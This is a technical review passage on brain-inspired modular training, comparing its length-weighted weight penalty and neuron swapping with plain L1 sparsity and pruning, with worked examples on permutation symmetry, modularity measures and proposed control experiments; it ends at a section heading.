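# Length-weighted weight penalties compared with plain L1 sparsity and pruning

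## Neuron positions, length-weighted penalties and the L1 baseline

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number (the weight of that connection), adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights and biases in many small steps to improve the network's predictions on a set of examples. In a fully connected network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so a layer of 300 neurons feeding a layer of 100 has 30,000 weights. After ordinary training, almost none of them are zero.

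That density hinders mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes, and how, from its weights and activity. The work would be easier if the network had modules, groups of neurons with strong connections among themselves and few to the rest. Brains have modules, and one explanation is that long nerve fibres use energy, take up space and delay signals. Artificial neurons have no location, so their connections have no length. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which places every neuron at a point in space and penalizes long connections more heavily than short ones during training. In drawings of the resulting networks, the connections often form a few distinct strands instead of the tangle seen in a conventional network.

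The length-weighted penalty also pushes most weights toward zero, which older methods do without using neuron positions. A network with few connections is easier to draw and more likely to split into separate parts, wherever its neurons are placed. The natural baseline for BIMT is therefore a network trained with a plain L1 penalty, which does not depend on neuron positions.

### The uniform L1 penalty and magnitude pruning

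A uniform L1 penalty adds to the prediction error the absolute values of all the weights, times a factor λ, the penalty strength:

training cost = prediction error + λ Σ|w|

L1 penalizes every connection at the same rate, λ per unit of absolute weight. To see why this produces zeros, suppose the prediction error for a single weight w is ½(w − b)², which is smallest at w = b. Adding the penalty moves the minimum to b − λ when b is above λ, to b + λ when b is below −λ, and to exactly 0 otherwise. At λ = 0.5, a useful weight of 2 shrinks to 1.5 and a marginal weight of 0.3 becomes 0. L2, the other common penalty, adds ½λw² instead and moves the minimum to b/(1 + λ), so the 0.3 becomes 0.2. No finite λ would bring it to zero, because the gradient of the squared penalty shrinks with the weight, while the L1 gradient keeps magnitude λ until the weight reaches zero.

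Tibshirani (1996) explained this for linear regression in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. When the input variables are orthonormal, the L1 solution moves each coefficient toward zero by a constant amount, stopping at zero, as in the example. For correlated inputs, the argument is geometric. With two coefficients, limiting the sum of their absolute values restricts them to a square standing on one corner. The best fit within the square sometimes lies at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. Limiting the sum of their squares instead gives a disc, which has no corners.

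An L1 penalty achieves less than this in neural networks, because the usual training methods take steps of finite size and jump over zero. *GD doesn't make the cut* (Kumar, 2024) considers the case where the penalty is the whole training cost. With a step size of 0.01 and λ = 1, a weight that starts at 0.5053 ends up alternating between 0.0053 and −0.0047. With λ = 100, each step has length 1 and the weight alternates between 0.5053 and −0.4947, so the stronger penalty leaves a larger weight. Kumar saw a similar effect in VGG16, an image classifier trained with plain gradient descent. With λ = 2, less than 0.2% of the parameters finished below 0.00001 in absolute value, compared with more than 90% under a far weaker penalty. A network trained with L1 is therefore sparse only after someone chooses a threshold and treats smaller weights as zero, and a larger λ does not guarantee a sparser network.

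Applying that threshold is called magnitude pruning. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) described the standard recipe in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. They train the network, delete every connection whose weight is below the threshold in absolute value, then retrain what remains. They set each layer's threshold as a multiple of the standard deviation of its weights. On AlexNet, another image classifier, this cut the number of parameters from 61 million to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. A variant fixes the share of weights to remove instead of the threshold. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) ranks the weights by absolute value and deletes the smallest until the removed fraction reaches a target, over several rounds of pruning and retraining.

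The choice of a fair baseline depends heavily on retraining. Han and colleagues found that accuracy began to fall once a third of the connections were left if they did not retrain the network, but only at about a tenth if they did. L1 gave better accuracy than L2 immediately after pruning but worse accuracy after retraining. The pruning test in *Seeing is Believing* has no retraining step. Liu and colleagues sort a finished network's parameters by size, zero everything below a threshold, and record the error on test data. They repeat this at different thresholds to produce a trade-off frontier, a curve of the best accuracy available at each level of sparsity. L1 suits this setting and is a reasonable baseline for it, but a weaker one than pruning with retraining.

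### How BIMT works

BIMT starts by laying the network out in space. In the two-dimensional version the neurons of a layer sit at equal intervals along a horizontal line of width A, and successive layers lie a vertical distance y* apart. Write u for a neuron's place along its line as a fraction between 0 and 1. The length of the connection between a neuron at u and a neuron at u′ in the next layer is then

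d = A|u − u′| + y*

The factor A is the locality scale. The preprint multiplies by A twice, once in the positions and once in the length, while the journal version of *Seeing Is Believing* (2023) multiplies by it only once. The length is the sum of the sideways and vertical distances between neurons. Liu and colleagues note that straight-line distance would also work, and for images they use a three-dimensional layout in which each layer is a sheet.

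The training cost multiplies each weight by the length of its connection:

training cost = prediction error + λ (Σ d|w| + Σ y*|b|)

where b now stands for the biases, which pay a flat rate. In the one-weight example, λd takes the place of λ, so a long connection has to reduce the prediction error by more than a short one in order to survive. How much more depends on the settings. For fitting formulas, Liu and colleagues use A = 2 and y* = 0.1. A connection straight across to the next layer then costs 0.1 per unit of weight and one from edge to edge costs nearly 2.1, about twenty-one times as much. For modular arithmetic and handwritten digits they use y* = 0.5, which brings the ratio down to about five. Only the ratio of A to y* matters here, since anyone can rescale y* to 1 and absorb the difference into λ. They also vary λ during training. In the formula-fitting runs it stands at 0.001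 for 5,000 steps, at 0.01 for the next 10,000 and at 0.001 again for the last 5,000.

Gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step, can leave long connections in place even under this penalty. Suppose two hidden neurons sit at opposite ends of their layer, and each has a weight of 1 from the input at the far end. Both feed a single output midway between them. With A = 2 and y* = 0.1, the two long connections add about 2.1 each to the penalty, or 4.2 in total. Swapping the two neurons' positions would reduce the total to 0.2 without changing the network's function. But gradient descent can get there only by weakening working connections and growing new ones in their place, and the prediction error may rise along the way.

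BIMT therefore makes such exchanges directly, in a step called neuron swapping. Every S training steps, it scores each neuron by summing the absolute values of all its incoming and outgoing weights, then picks the k highest-scoring neurons in each layer. For each of these, it tests a swap with every other neuron in the layer, moving the weights along with the neurons, and makes the swap that lowers Σ d|w| the most, if any does. It tests only k neurons per layer because trying every ordering would take far too long. Liu and colleagues use S = 200 throughout, with k = 6 for formulas and k = 30 for the larger tasks. By default, BIMT can also reorder the inputs and the outputs, but image pixels stay in place.

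Liu and colleagues use a separate rule to draw the pictures. Each weight is a line, blue if positive and red if negative, with a thickness proportional to its size relative to the largest weight in the same layer. They draw every weight, but small ones are too thin to see, so a drawing can look sparse even though nobody has pruned the network.

Distance penalties predate BIMT. Liu and colleagues credit simulations of evolution in which tiny networks were penalized for their connections. *Biologically-Inspired Spatial Neural Networks* (2019) put a "spatial L1 penalty" on connections between distant neurons. Its neuron positions are trainable, and a repulsive term keeps the neurons from collecting in one spot. BIMT instead fixes the available positions and swaps neurons between them.

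### Four versions of the penalty

Setting A = 0 makes every length equal to y*, and the length-weighted penalty becomes a uniform L1 penalty of strength λy*. Setting S to infinity turns off the swaps. Liu and colleagues use these two settings to define four penalised versions, which they compare with an unpenalised "vanilla" network.

| Version | Training penalty | Swaps | What the positions affect |
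|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | uniform | none | nothing |
| L1 + local | length-weighted | none | the weights |
| L1 + swap | uniform | every S steps | the order of the neurons |
| L1 + local + swap (BIMT) | length-weighted | every S steps | both |

The L1 + swap version in the third row must still measure lengths when it decides on swaps, because if A were zero in the swap rule as well, no exchange could lower the cost and no swap would ever happen. The authors also say that all their versions except vanilla and plain L1 encourage locality. The first row is the one where the coordinates play no part in training. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) reuses the same five training regimes.

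In recurrent networks, hidden neurons feed back into one another at the next time step. For these networks, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) write the penalty in *Growing Brains* as two terms, a uniform L1 sum plus A times a distance-weighted sum over the connections among the hidden neurons. As before, setting A = 0 leaves plain L1.

### Measuring modules

A drawing can suggest modules, but comparing networks takes a number. The usual one is Newman modularity, Q. In words, from Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, it is, up to a constant factor, the number of connections inside groups minus the number to expect if the connections fell at random. Newman, in *Analysis of weighted networks*, extends it to connections of unequal strength:

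Q = (1/2m) Σ [aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of neurons i and j. The strength of the connection between them is aᵢⱼ, the total strength of neuron i's connections is kᵢ (its degree), and the total strength in the whole network is m. The last factor is 1 if i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Q is 0 for a division no better than chance, and its maximum is 1. Newman treats values of about 0.3 or more as the usual sign of a good division. The formula assumes that strengths are never negative, so for a neural network one would ordinarily use the absolute values of the weights.

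Six neurons form two triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6, with one extra connection between 3 and 4. All connections have strength 1. Six of the seven connections (m = 7) lie inside a triangle, a share of 0.857. Neurons 3 and 4 have degree 3 and the others have degree 2, so the degrees in each triangle add up to 7 out of a total of 14. Random placement would put (7/14)² + (7/14)² = 0.5 of the connections inside the groups. Q is the difference, 0.857 − 0.5 = 0.357, which matches the figure in the documentation for NetworkX's *modularity* function. Putting all six neurons into one group gives Q = 0.

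Reducing the weight of the bridge between the triangles from 1 to 0.1 raises Q to 0.48, and deleting the bridge raises it to 0.5. The calculation doesn't use neuron positions, so a penalty that removes weak links between groups can raise Q whether or not it depends on geometry. A high Q in a BIMT network therefore means little without an L1 network to compare it with.

Q also depends on how the neurons are grouped. NetworkX offers a greedy search that repeatedly merges groups to increase Q. Such a search can miss the best grouping, so different software may return different values for the same network. In layered networks, neurons in the same layer never connect to each other, yet the chance term still counts those pairs when they share a group. Comparing training methods on a single architecture is therefore safer than comparing across architectures.

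Groups found from the weights in this way are structural modules. Functional modules are groups of neurons that are active together or serve the same task, regardless of how they are connected. Liu and colleagues, in the recurrent-network paper, find them by clustering neurons according to how strongly each one's activity varies in each task. They use the term anatomical modularity when neurons in the same functional cluster also have strong mutual connections and sit close together. Unlike Q, the closeness condition depends directly on the neurons' coordinates, and it favours a method that arranges neurons by position. Structure is an unreliable guide to function. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that functional specialisation appeared only at extreme levels of structural modularity.

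### What geometry might add

An L1 baseline that keeps the L1 penalty and pruning but removes the neuron coordinates tests which of BIMT's claimed benefits depend on those coordinates. Length weighting could in principle favor short connections, so that a different set of weights survives training. It could also make diagrams of the network legible, since neurons that work together end up side by side. Post-hoc layout might do the same without retraining, by rearranging a finished network's neurons only for the drawing.

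A length-weighted penalty could also break the symmetry between hidden neurons. Under a uniform penalty, the hidden neurons in a layer are interchangeable, and Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. But unequal penalties of any kind might be enough to break the symmetry. A shuffled-distance control, which keeps the same set of lengths but assigns them to connections at random, would test this.

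Each of these has to be worth the accuracy lost, and comparing two networks trained at the same λ is a poor way to measure that loss. With A = 2 and y* = 0.1, the average sideways distance between neurons in two wide layers is about a third of the line's width, which makes the average connection length about 0.77. Setting A = 0 alone reduces every length to 0.1. The penalty on a dense network is then almost eight times smaller at the same λ, so a difference in sparsity or test error could come from the total size of the penalty alone. It is fairer to tune λ separately for each method, or to vary it and compare whole trade-off frontiers.

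## What neuron positions can and cannot change

Some effects of a length-weighted penalty can be derived algebraically, without training a network. The same algebra predicts that neuron swapping on its own should change only how an L1 network is drawn. It also shows which extra experiments would separate the effects of geometry and sparsity.

### Renumbering the hidden neurons

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x). Row i of W₁ holds the weights into hidden neuron i, column i of W₂ holds the weights out of it, and σ is the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its own total. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying by it reorders a list. Replacing W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ therefore renumbers the hidden neurons. The output stays the same, as Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) show in *The Empirical Impact of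 Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*:

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

The first step works because σ is the same for every neuron, so reordering the neurons before or after applying it gives the same result. The second step works because Pᵀ undoes P.

In a network with two hidden neurons, let W₁ have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and let W₂ be the single row (1, −1). The output is σ(2x₁) − σ(3x₂). Swapping the neurons gives W₁ the rows (0, 3) and (2, 0) and changes W₂ to (−1, 1). The output is then −σ(3x₂) + σ(2x₁), which is the same. The absolute values of the weights still add up to 7, because the swap only reorders the entries of each matrix. Newman modularity, Q, doesn't change either, because it depends on the strength of each connection and on which neurons share a group, and the swap affects neither.

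Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function, uniform L1 penalty and Q unchanged. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of four neurons has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings, which give 24 equivalent copies of the network, or fewer if two neurons have identical weights. Two such layers give 576 copies, and a single layer of 100 neurons gives about 10¹⁵⁸.

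Unequal lengths remove nearly all of this symmetry from the penalty. Place two inputs at the ends of their line and four hidden neurons at equal intervals from one end to the other. With the formula-fitting settings, A = 2 and y* = 0.1, the lengths are:

| Hidden neuron | Length to left input | Length to right input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 2.10 | 0.10 |

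No two rows match, so no renumbering of the hidden neurons leaves the length-weighted penalty unchanged for every choice of weights. However, if the layout is symmetric about its center and the inputs and outputs can move too, reversing every layer from left to right preserves all the lengths. The 24 copies still compute the same function and have the same Q, but they have different penalties, and swapping neurons is a way to find a copy with a low penalty.

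### Does the symmetry prevent modules?

Liu and colleagues conjecture that this symmetry is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. But a symmetric training loss only guarantees that renumbering the neurons in a network at one minimum gives another minimum, and the networks at all of these minima could be modular.

For example, a network with two hidden neurons and no nonlinearity might have to reproduce its two inputs, y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. One exact solution passes each input through its own hidden neuron, with four weights of 1 and the other four zero. In another, one hidden neuron computes 0.707(x₁ + x₂), the other computes 0.707(x₁ − x₂), and the outputs recombine them, which takes eight weights of size 0.707.

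| Solution | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | Sum of squared weights (L2) | Best Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strands | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Mixed | 5.66 | 4 | 0 |

Swapping the two hidden neurons changes neither the L1 nor the L2 penalty, so swapping them in the strand network gives a second strand network with the same penalty. The L2 penalty is the same for the strand and mixed solutions, but the L1 penalty is 41% higher for the mixed one, and no exact solution has an L1 sum below 4. A penalty can therefore be fully symmetric in the hidden neurons and still have only modular minima. In this example, modularity depends on whether the penalty increases with mixing.

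Results from trained networks are consistent with this. In the journal version of the BIMT paper, Liu and colleagues report that on their first formula-fitting task, the uniform L1 penalty raised Q from 0.207 to 0.512, and BIMT raised it to 0.581. L1 raised the average Q on six of their eight tasks. The L1 networks kept their permutation symmetry throughout.

BIMT's training loss has a symmetric counterpart, which stays the same when hidden neurons are reordered. A network's shortest wiring is the lowest value of Σ d|w| that any ordering of its hidden neurons can reach. All reordered copies of the network share this value, so the prediction error plus λ times the shortest wiring is a symmetric loss. The two losses have the same minimum, because the best network under a length-weighted penalty already has its neurons in the best order. If BIMT finds more modular networks than L1 does, it must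 be because BIMT penalizes something different or because broken symmetry helps gradient descent.

Some evidence suggests that symmetry affects how training proceeds. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) shows that permutation symmetry tends to make neurons identical. If two hidden neurons start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same gradient at every step and stay identical. In *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024) started networks for recognizing handwritten digits with a fraction of their hidden neurons identical. Ordinary training did not escape this state, but when they removed the symmetry, the starting point no longer affected the final result. Unequal lengths would also make two identical neurons diverge, but random initial weights normally make neurons differ already,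 and having fewer duplicate neurons doesn't mean a network has modules.

The conjecture holds better for anatomical modularity, which requires neurons with the same function to sit close together. In the recurrent-network paper, Liu and colleagues argue that, because of permutation symmetry, nothing in training favors it in fully connected layers. A stronger claim is possible if the initial weights are random and the training rule ignores positions. All orderings of the finished network's neurons are then equally likely, so an L1 network's layout is random, and a spatial measure will show no order beyond chance, however modular the wiring is.

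### Swapping neurons under a uniform penalty

The same argument applies to L1 + swap, which uses a uniform penalty and lets neurons trade places to shorten the wiring. Suppose plain L1 and L1 + swap start from the same weights and use the same examples in the same order. The two networks are identical until the first swap, which renumbers some neurons in one of them. Renumbering doesn't change the training objective, so the swapped network's gradient is the original gradient with its entries renumbered to match. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights, so the networks remain renumbered copies of each other after every later step and swap.

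L1 + swap should therefore produce the plain L1 network with its neurons in a different order. The two networks should have the same accuracy, sparsity, pruning behavior and Q, and differ only in measures that use the coordinates, such as total wiring length. Liu and colleagues describe their L1 network as "neither modular nor optimally sparse", yet they find that adding swaps alone gives a reasonably interpretable network. If the two networks differ only in neuron order, any modules visible in the drawing of the L1 + swap network are also present in the plain L1 network.

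In practice, the match can be inexact because computers round their sums and renumbering the neurons changes the order of addition. Liu and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of only 10⁻⁶ in the initial weights led to a visibly different network for modular addition, although the modules mostly stayed in the same positions. Rounding differences may therefore cause paired runs to produce different networks, but averages over many runs should still agree.

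The optimizer could cause a larger disturbance. Liu and colleagues train with Adam, which sets the size of each weight's steps using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. These averages have to move with the weights for the equivalence to hold. Otherwise a neuron continues training with another neuron's averages. At Adam's usual decay rate of 0.999 per step, 82% of the inherited squared-gradient average would remain 200 steps later, when the next round of swaps is due. If a neuron with large gradients inherited the averages of one with gradients near zero, it would soon take steps about six times too large, assuming its own gradient stayed steady.

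The paper describes a swap as an exchange of incoming and outgoing weights, but does not say whether the averages move with them. The public code, KindXiaoming's *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)*, lists notebooks for the six main tasks but none for the experiment that compared the penalties. Even if the averages did not move, it is hard to see why the resulting disruptions would push a network toward modules.

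Unless the optimizer interferes, a gap between L1 and L1 + swap on any non-visual measure is an estimate of run-to-run noise. If the gap between L1 and BIMT on the same measure is no larger, that gap is weak evidence that geometry has an effect.

### Which connections survive

Length weighting inside the penalty does change the network itself. Consider a weight that is currently zero, and let g be the gradient of the prediction error with respect to it. Moving the weight a small distance ε away from zero lowers the error by at most about |g|ε and raises the penalty by λdε. The weight therefore stays at zero as long as

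|g| < λd

A uniform penalty applies the same threshold to every connection. With length weighting at λ = 0.01, A = 2 and y* = 0.1, the threshold ranges from 0.001 for a connection straight across to 0.021 for one from edge to edge.

This can reverse the choice between two connections. Suppose the error gradient is 0.005 for the shortest connection and 0.015 for the longest. The length-weighted penalty lets the short connection grow and holds the long one at zero. A uniform penalty with a threshold of 0.01 does the opposite. Each leaves one connection, so the networks are equally sparse, but their wiring differs in a way that rearranging the drawing later can't undo, and they may compute different functions.

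The condition applies to one weight at one moment, with neuron positions fixed. A long connection can become short when a neuron moves, so length weighting only has a lasting effect on wiring that no ordering can make compact. Suppose one hidden neuron reads two inputs at opposite ends of their line, with a weight of 1 from each. The two connection lengths add up to 2.2 wherever the neuron sits. With two separate hidden neurons, each directly across from its own input, the lengths would add up to 0.2. A uniform penalty is the same for both arrangements because the weights are the same. Length weighting therefore discourages neurons that combine distant inputs. If the inputs can also move, the two can be placed side by side, and the extra penalty remains only when different neurons need conflicting groupings of inputs.

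Compact wiring need not be modular in the ordinary sense. Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* that minimizing wiring cost alone would tend to produce a regular, lattice-like network. Such a network can still have a high Q. Take a chain of 101 neurons joined by 100 connections of equal strength, and cut it into ten groups of about ten neurons. Only nine connections cross between groups, so 91% lie within them. About 10% would do so by chance, which gives a Q of about 0.81. Yet the chain has no natural boundaries, and the cuts could go in other places just as well. A length-weighted penalty could therefore raise Q by making a network's connections local, without giving it distinct parts.

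### Matching the strength of the penalties

To compare the wiring that survives under the two penalties, someone has to decide how strong the uniform one should be. Setting A = 0 alone makes it almost eight times weaker on average, which favors a denser L1 network, while also raising λ to 0.077 restores the average. The charges per unit of weight at y* = 0.1 are:

| Penalty | Shortest connection | Average connection | Longest connection |
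|---|---|---|---|
| Length-weighted, A = 2, λ = 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0077 | 0.021 |
| Uniform, same λ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Uniform, λ raised to 0.077 | 0.0077 | 0.0077 | 0.0077 |

The size of the mismatch depends on the settings. At y* = 0.5, the value used for modular arithmetic and digits, the average length is about 1.17 and the ratio falls to 2.3. The recurrent networks are less affected because their penalty keeps its separate uniform term when A = 0. With neurons spread evenly over a unit square, going from A = 1 to A = 0 lowers the average penalty factor on a connection between hidden neurons from about 1.67 to 1.

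Raising λ for the L1 network until the average penalties per unit of weight match introduces the opposite bias. The averages match only while the networks are dense. As training removes long connections from the length-weighted network, the average penalty on its remaining weights falls closer to 0.001 per unit, while the penalty on the L1 network's remaining weights stays at 0.0077. A higher penalty shrinks useful weights more and reduces accuracy. The L1 network will therefore probably look too dense at the same λ, and may look too inaccurate at the same average penalty.

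### Controls that would isolate the geometry

One control is to match the networks on sparsity. For each penalty, a researcher trains networks over a range of λ, prunes them to the same number of weights, and keeps the most accurate at each size. If BIMT still has a higher Q at equal size and similar accuracy, sparsity alone doesn't explain the difference. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues write that understanding BIMT's benefits will require a "careful disentanglement of network sparsity and modularity". Matching sparsity addresses that, but it doesn't show whether the difference comes from the geometry or merely from penalizing some weights more than others.

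To compare the drawings fairly, the researcher applies BIMT's swap rule to a finished L1 network until no swap shortens the wiring. This post-hoc layout leaves the network's function and Q unchanged. If the new drawing is as readable as BIMT's, readability is no reason to train with distances. If BIMT's wiring is still shorter, length weighting has probably produced a network that is easier to lay out. Without this step, BIMT has an automatic advantage on any measure of wiring length, because the L1 network's neurons are in random order. This caution applies to the recurrent-network paper, where Liu and colleagues use wiring length as one of their two measures of sparsity.

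Post-hoc layout could also give a poor result because the search missed a better arrangement. The swap rule changes one layer at a time and, according to the journal version, cannot fix global problems. Suppose two strands cross between the inputs and the first hidden layer, then run parallel through several more layers. Swapping the strands in one middle layer would add crossings on both sides of it, so the rule rejects the move, even though swapping them in every layer might shorten the total connection length. A careful test would try many starting orders, or swap groups of neurons in several layers at once.

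The shuffled-distance control tests the effect of the geometry itself by randomly reassigning the lengths between two layers to the connections before training. The average length is unchanged, so the same λ gives the same penalty on a network whose weights are all equal in size. The permutation symmetry is still broken, and swapping neurons can still lower the penalty, but neighboring neurons no longer have short connections to mostly the same inputs. In a pair of layers with 100 neurons each, a hidden neuron away from the edges normally has about ten inputs within a twentieth of the line's width, and it shares about nine of them with the hidden neuron next to it. After shuffling, if each neuron has ten lightly penalized inputs chosen at random, the two share about one.

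If networks trained on shuffled lengths were as modular as BIMT's, unequal penalties would be enough to produce that modularity without the geometry. If they were no more modular than L1 networks of the same sparsity, BIMT's advantage would come from neighboring neurons having lightly penalized connections to the same partners. They could also be less modular than L1 networks, since a random set of lightly penalized connections may link neurons that handle naturally separate parts of a task.

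No published study appears to have trained networks on shuffled lengths and measured their modularity. Doing so would take little compute, since the BIMT examples run on a single CPU, usually in minutes. Several related experiments change the distances in other ways. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) compares recurrent networks under plain L1 with others under a distance-weighted penalty, which tests geometry and unequal penalties together. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, replaced artificial grid coordinates with the measured positions of neurons in mouse visual cortex and found better accuracy on three decision tasks. However, both layouts are real geometries, unlike shuffled lengths, and they may also differ in their range of lengths.

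The study by Beyh and colleagues comes closest to a shuffled-distance control. They trained recurrent networks of 100 neurons on a memory task and assigned each neuron to a region of the human brain. The training loss pushed weights between nearby regions to be stronger. They then shuffled the geometry by rotating the regions' coordinates on a sphere and matching each rotated region to an original one, and they retrained 1,000 networks on 200 such layouts. They measured how well each network's activity accounted for brain scans of people doing a similar task, in standard deviations above a random baseline. Networks with the true layout scored 5.54 on average, those with rotated layouts scored 3.42, and those trained without distances scored around zero. The true layout beat all 200 alternatives, but the rotated layouts still produced more than half of the effect on average.

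The rotations keep nearby regions mostly together, so all these networks had a usable geometry. Shuffling whole positions would do nothing in a network without fixed input and output regions, because it would only renumber the hidden neurons. It has an effect here because inputs enter through the same 14 visual regions and outputs leave through the same 27 others, whatever their coordinates. Removing the geometry requires shuffling the individual lengths. Beyh and colleagues used a squared-weight penalty instead of L1 and did not use the rotated networks to test for modularity.

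### Breaking the symmetry without distances

If permutation symmetry were the main obstacle to modules, any method that removes it should help, whether or not it gives neurons coordinates. Lim and colleagues remove it by freezing a few randomly chosen incoming weights of each neuron at random values. Each neuron has a different pattern of frozen weights, so no two are interchangeable. They also tried a nonlinear function that mixes the neurons' totals, so that reordering the totals before applying it gives a different result from reordering them afterward.

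Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks shows the effect. With ordinary networks, the average usually performs badly because neuron 3 in one may do the job of neuron 17 in the other. When the networks shared the same frozen weights, the average performed well, even though no one had matched up their neurons first. Breaking the symmetry evidently ties roles to particular neurons. Lim and colleagues did not study whether it also sorts those roles into modules. *The Empirical Impact of Reducing Symmetries on the Performance of Deep Ensembles* (2025) applies their freezing method to combinations of several networks and also examines performance.

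Ziyin and colleagues come closer to a shuffled-distance control. Their method shifts the weights by fixed random amounts and adds a squared-weight penalty. In the more general form, each weight also has its own penalty factor, drawn at random from a narrow range around 1, so the penalty varies between weights but doesn't depend on neuron positions. However, it shrinks weights without setting them to zero, and the researchers measure how well networks train and perform but don't report a modularity score.

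Their theory suggests a sharper test of the conjecture. Multiplying each weight's L1 penalty by a random factor between 0.99 and 1.01 would, mathematically, remove the permutation symmetry as completely as BIMT's twenty-one-fold range of lengths does. If symmetry itself were the obstacle, even this tiny variation should make networks more modular. But such a weak break may have no practical effect. Lim and colleagues found that their frozen weights had to be far larger than typical trained weights, with a standard deviation of around 1 compared with 0.03. Widening the range of random factors step by step, up to the full range of BIMT's lengths, would show whether modularity rises as the penalties become more unequal.

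Pruning can also remove the symmetry. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) includes sparse networks among those whose hidden neurons are no longer interchangeable. Pruning an L1 network and retraining it with the deleted connections held at zero leaves most hidden neurons with their own set of allowed connections, so swapping two of them would require connections that no longer exist. A baseline that combines L1, pruning and retraining therefore breaks much of the symmetry during retraining, without giving any neuron a position.

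## Modules in networks trained with sparsity and pruning but no positions

Pruning can remove most of a network's permutation symmetry without giving neurons positions, but it doesn't necessarily create modules. Several groups have looked for modules in networks made sparse without positions. Some found clear modules, while others found that the networks were little more modular than before training.

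### Counting connections instead of measuring them

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used simulated evolution to train tiny networks on an eight-pixel "retina". A network had to decide whether the left and right halves both showed an object from a predefined list. It could judge each half separately and combine the answers at the end. The three hidden layers had at most eight, four and two neurons, which allowed 106 connections, and the weights were whole numbers from −2 to 2. In one set of 50 runs, networks were selected for accuracy alone. In another, selection also favored a low connection cost, but the algorithm considered it only a quarter of the time.

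After 25,000 generations, the median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. Clune and colleagues then split each network into the two groups that gave the highest Q. The left and right pixels fell into different groups in 56% of the runs with a cost and in none of the others. The median network with a cost classified all 256 patterns correctly, compared with 98% for the median network without one, perhaps because smaller networks have fewer parameters to tune.

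The default cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, resembles an early length-weighted penalty, but only the inputs and outputs had fixed coordinates. Before computing the cost, Clune and colleagues placed the hidden neurons where they minimized the total. Renumbering the hidden neurons therefore leaves the cost unchanged, as with the shortest-wiring loss described earlier. Modules evolved even though the cost had this permutation symmetry.

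Another version penalized the number of connections, regardless of geometry. Q and accuracy were again significantly higher than without a penalty, and Clune and colleagues describe the results as qualitatively similar to those with the length penalty. The article plots Q for this version without stating a value, so Q may differ modestly between the two penalties. In a separate test, the researchers kept the length penalty but shuffled the input coordinates at the start of each run, so the pixels of each half were no longer grouped together. Q was then 0.35, not significantly different from the original 0.42.

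A penalty on the number of connections was enough to produce modules on this task. This penalty is closer to pruning than to L1, because it penalizes a weight of 2 no more than a weight of 1. It also raises Q when the task has no separable parts. When networks had to report whether any four pixels were on, which requires all eight inputs, those trained with the penalty had a higher Q than those without it, though lower than on the retina task. Among randomly generated networks, those with fewer connections also tended to be more modular. Some of the increase in Q therefore comes from having few connections, whatever the network computes. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) that penalizing connections also made evolved networks hierarchical.

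### The normalized cut

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in larger networks trained by gradient descent. Their measure is the normalized cut, or n-cut. For each group of neurons X, it takes the strength of the connections that leave the group as a fraction of the total strength of its neurons' connections. It then adds up these fractions:

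n-cut = Σ W(X, rest) / vol(X)

Here W(X, rest) is the total strength of the connections leaving group X, and vol(X) is the sum of its neurons' degrees. A more modular network has a lower n-cut but a higher Q. In the earlier example of two triangles joined by a bridge, one connection leaves each triangle and the degrees in each add up to 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29. Weakening the bridge from 1 to 0.1 lowers the n-cut to 0.03.

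Filan and colleagues divide every network into 12 groups with an algorithm called spectral clustering. The n-cut divided by 12 is then the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group. Their untrained networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of the strength left. If all k groups have the same total strength, n-cut converts directly to Q:

Q = 1 − (1 + n-cut)/k

This gives 0.357 for the triangles, as before, and about 0.06 for an untrained network in 12 groups.

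A few large weights among many small ones can lower the n-cut wherever they are. To account for this, Filan and colleagues make 50 copies of each network and randomly shuffle the weights within each layer of the copies. They call a low n-cut absolute clusterability. A network is relatively clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled copies. The copies have the same sparsity and weight sizes as the original, so relative clusterability depends only on how training arranged the weights.

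### L1 and pruning in image classifiers

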